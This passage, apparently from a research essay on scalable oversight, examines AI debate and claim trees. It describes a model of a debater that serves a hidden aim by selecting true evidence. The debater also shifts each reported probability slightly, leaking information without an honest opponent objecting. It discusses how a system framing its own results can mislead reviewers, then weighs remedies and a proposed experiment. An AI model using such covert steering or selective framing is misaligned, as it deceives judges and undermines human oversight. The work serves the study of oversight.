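An AI system can also influence people by choosing which true evidence to present. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. By choosing evidence that points to poor maintenance, the debater can win honestly while promoting this second idea, which nobody is examining.

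In their formal model, Φ measures success at the official task and Ψ measures progress toward the hidden aim. The system considers only strategies σ that do well enough at the task, so that E[Φ(σ)] ≥ γ. Among these, it chooses the one that maximises

E[Φ(σ) + λΨ(σ)],

where λ is the weight it gives to the hidden aim. The danger arises when many strategies succeed at the task, because the system can then choose between them on other grounds.

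Holland and colleagues apply this to a debate in which one side reports a probability at each of T steps and the other side can challenge it. The first side shifts every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest opponent will hardly ever have grounds to object, and the chance of winning stays within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal value. The number d is larger when small errors in the reports have more effect on the final answer. Meanwhile, the amount of information that the judge receives about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

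h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the initial uncertainty about that fact. Tiny shifts can therefore add up over a long debate.

However, the debate would have to be very long. In the least sensitive case covered by the theorem, d is 150 and Δ must be below 1/2,400. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, although the theorem leaves a constant factor open. The result also concerns how much information the judge could extract, not whether people would believe it, and Holland and colleagues did no experiments with people. Selecting evidence can steer someone much faster, since a single photograph of a rusty joint might be enough.

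A proposed partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average shift over the last N steps, which can reveal biases too small to notice in one step. This requires each report to have a correct value. A selection of evidence has no such value, so a reviewer would need to see the evidence the debater left out.

Claim trees offer some protection, because a judge who sees only one step is hard to influence by selecting which other steps to include. But the person who acts on the result will probably read the whole tree, and the selection of steps can mislead them even if every judge was right.

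### Who writes the tree

The system under review is best placed to write the tree of claims because it has the most information about what was tried and what failed. But it may also have the strongest interest in the outcome. If it writes the tree, it chooses the measure, the wording of the root claim and which comparisons to include.

With METR's data, a developer who wanted to advertise Sol could have written a tree supporting the 270-hour figure, and one who wanted to avoid safety restrictions could have written a tree supporting the 11.3-hour figure. Neither tree would have needed a false leaf claim. An AI system trained to get its results accepted might do something similar without planning to deceive anyone.

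Outsiders have less reason to favour a particular answer, and in the cases of Sol and Astra, the outside evaluators published the alternative figures side by side. But outsiders can split into claims only the work they know about, so they can't add a claim about an experiment that is missing from the logs.

As a sensible compromise, whoever will rely on the result would write the root claim before the work starts and say what evidence would count for and against it. The AI system would then supply the evidence, and an outsider with access to the full records would add any missing claims. Eigner and colleagues also have a person state the claims and the conditions for accepting them. Their auditor, which may be an AI system, sees the agreed claims, the source and the final artefacts, but not the reasoning of whoever built those artefacts. They haven't measured whether this leads to better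 verdicts.

### Four remedies

Fixing the claims before the experiment stops researchers from choosing the most flattering rule afterwards. Eigner and colleagues add a list of ten changes that need a person's approval, such as replacing a claim with an easier one or loosening a test. They have tried the fixed claims on only two short mathematical statements and didn't run the audit on either. A rule set in advance can still be a bad one. METR's usual rule gives 11.3 hours for Sol, but METR doesn't trust that figure. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were in place before any of the models in the audit attempted them.

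A second remedy is to have several people or AI systems write trees independently. If two people were asked how well Astra plays ARC-AGI-3, they might choose different harnesses and discover that the choice matters. But both would probably have relied on the same SWE-bench tests. In Eigner and colleagues' system, one AI writes all the versions, so it can make the same mistake in each.

*Theoria* provides some indirect support for using different methods. Saldivar and Slivinski compared it with two AI judges that rated whole solutions, and each of the three approved 105 answers. Between them, they approved wrong answers to 15 problems, but all three did so on only two of these problems. The comparison tested different ways to check the same answers, rather than different claim trees.

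Reviewers could also work through a standing list of questions about omissions:

- What other reasonable ways of scoring are there, and what result does each give?
- Which runs, test items or experiments did the researchers leave out, and why?
- Would the test accept a correct answer in a different form, and would it reject a wrong one?
- Could the model have seen the answers during training?
- What result would have led the researchers to the opposite conclusion?

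The first question would have brought out METR's three figures. The third could have exposed the *get_annotation* problem, and a non-expert could have confirmed it by searching the description for that name. Judging whether an alternative is reasonable takes more knowledge. Ought's judges often overlooked missing evidence, but they had no such list of questions. The closest test is *Theoria*, which succeeded with hidden assumptions but used AI judges and planted errors rather than people reviewing research.

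The remaining option is to have an expert review only the framing, and the SWE-bench audits provide evidence about how this might work. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem, yet at least 82 faulty ones got through. The 2026 reviewers had the advantage of seeing 64 attempts at each problem, which helped them know where to look. This suggests that a framing expert should see the results and the failed runs as well as the plan. The expert may then be harsher on results they dislike, so it would help if they wrote down their view of the measure before seeing the results. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers similarly formed their own judgment before they looked at the AI system's analysis.

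Such reviews take a lot of work. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems means at least 828 separate reviews. That effort is easier to justify for a benchmark, because one audit helps everyone who uses it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, now carries the label "Flawed". An expert has to start again with each new experiment, although this should still take less work than reviewing the whole result.

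### An experiment to compare them

Eigner and colleagues suggest test sets in which the correct verdict for each claim is known in advance. Organisers could build one for framing choices by collecting finished studies with complete records and asking experts to recalculate each result under every alternative framing they consider reasonable. A result would count as fragile if any of them reversed the conclusion, and as robust otherwise.

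Two AI systems would then each write a claim tree for every result, one instructed to get the result accepted and the other to present it as fairly as possible. Both could use only true leaf claims. Different groups of non-experts would judge the trees. One group would have no extra help, and each of the others would have one aid: a root claim written by someone who knew only the research question, a second tree, the list of questions, or an expert's notes on the framing.

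The organisers would count how many fragile results each group accepted and how many robust ones it rejected. They would need about 80 fragile results per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false acceptances from 40% to 20%. If non-experts accepted many more fragile results when the tree's writer wanted approval, developers shouldn't let a system write the tree for its own work. Developers could save the experts for disputed cases if the list of questions helped almost as much as the expert's notes.
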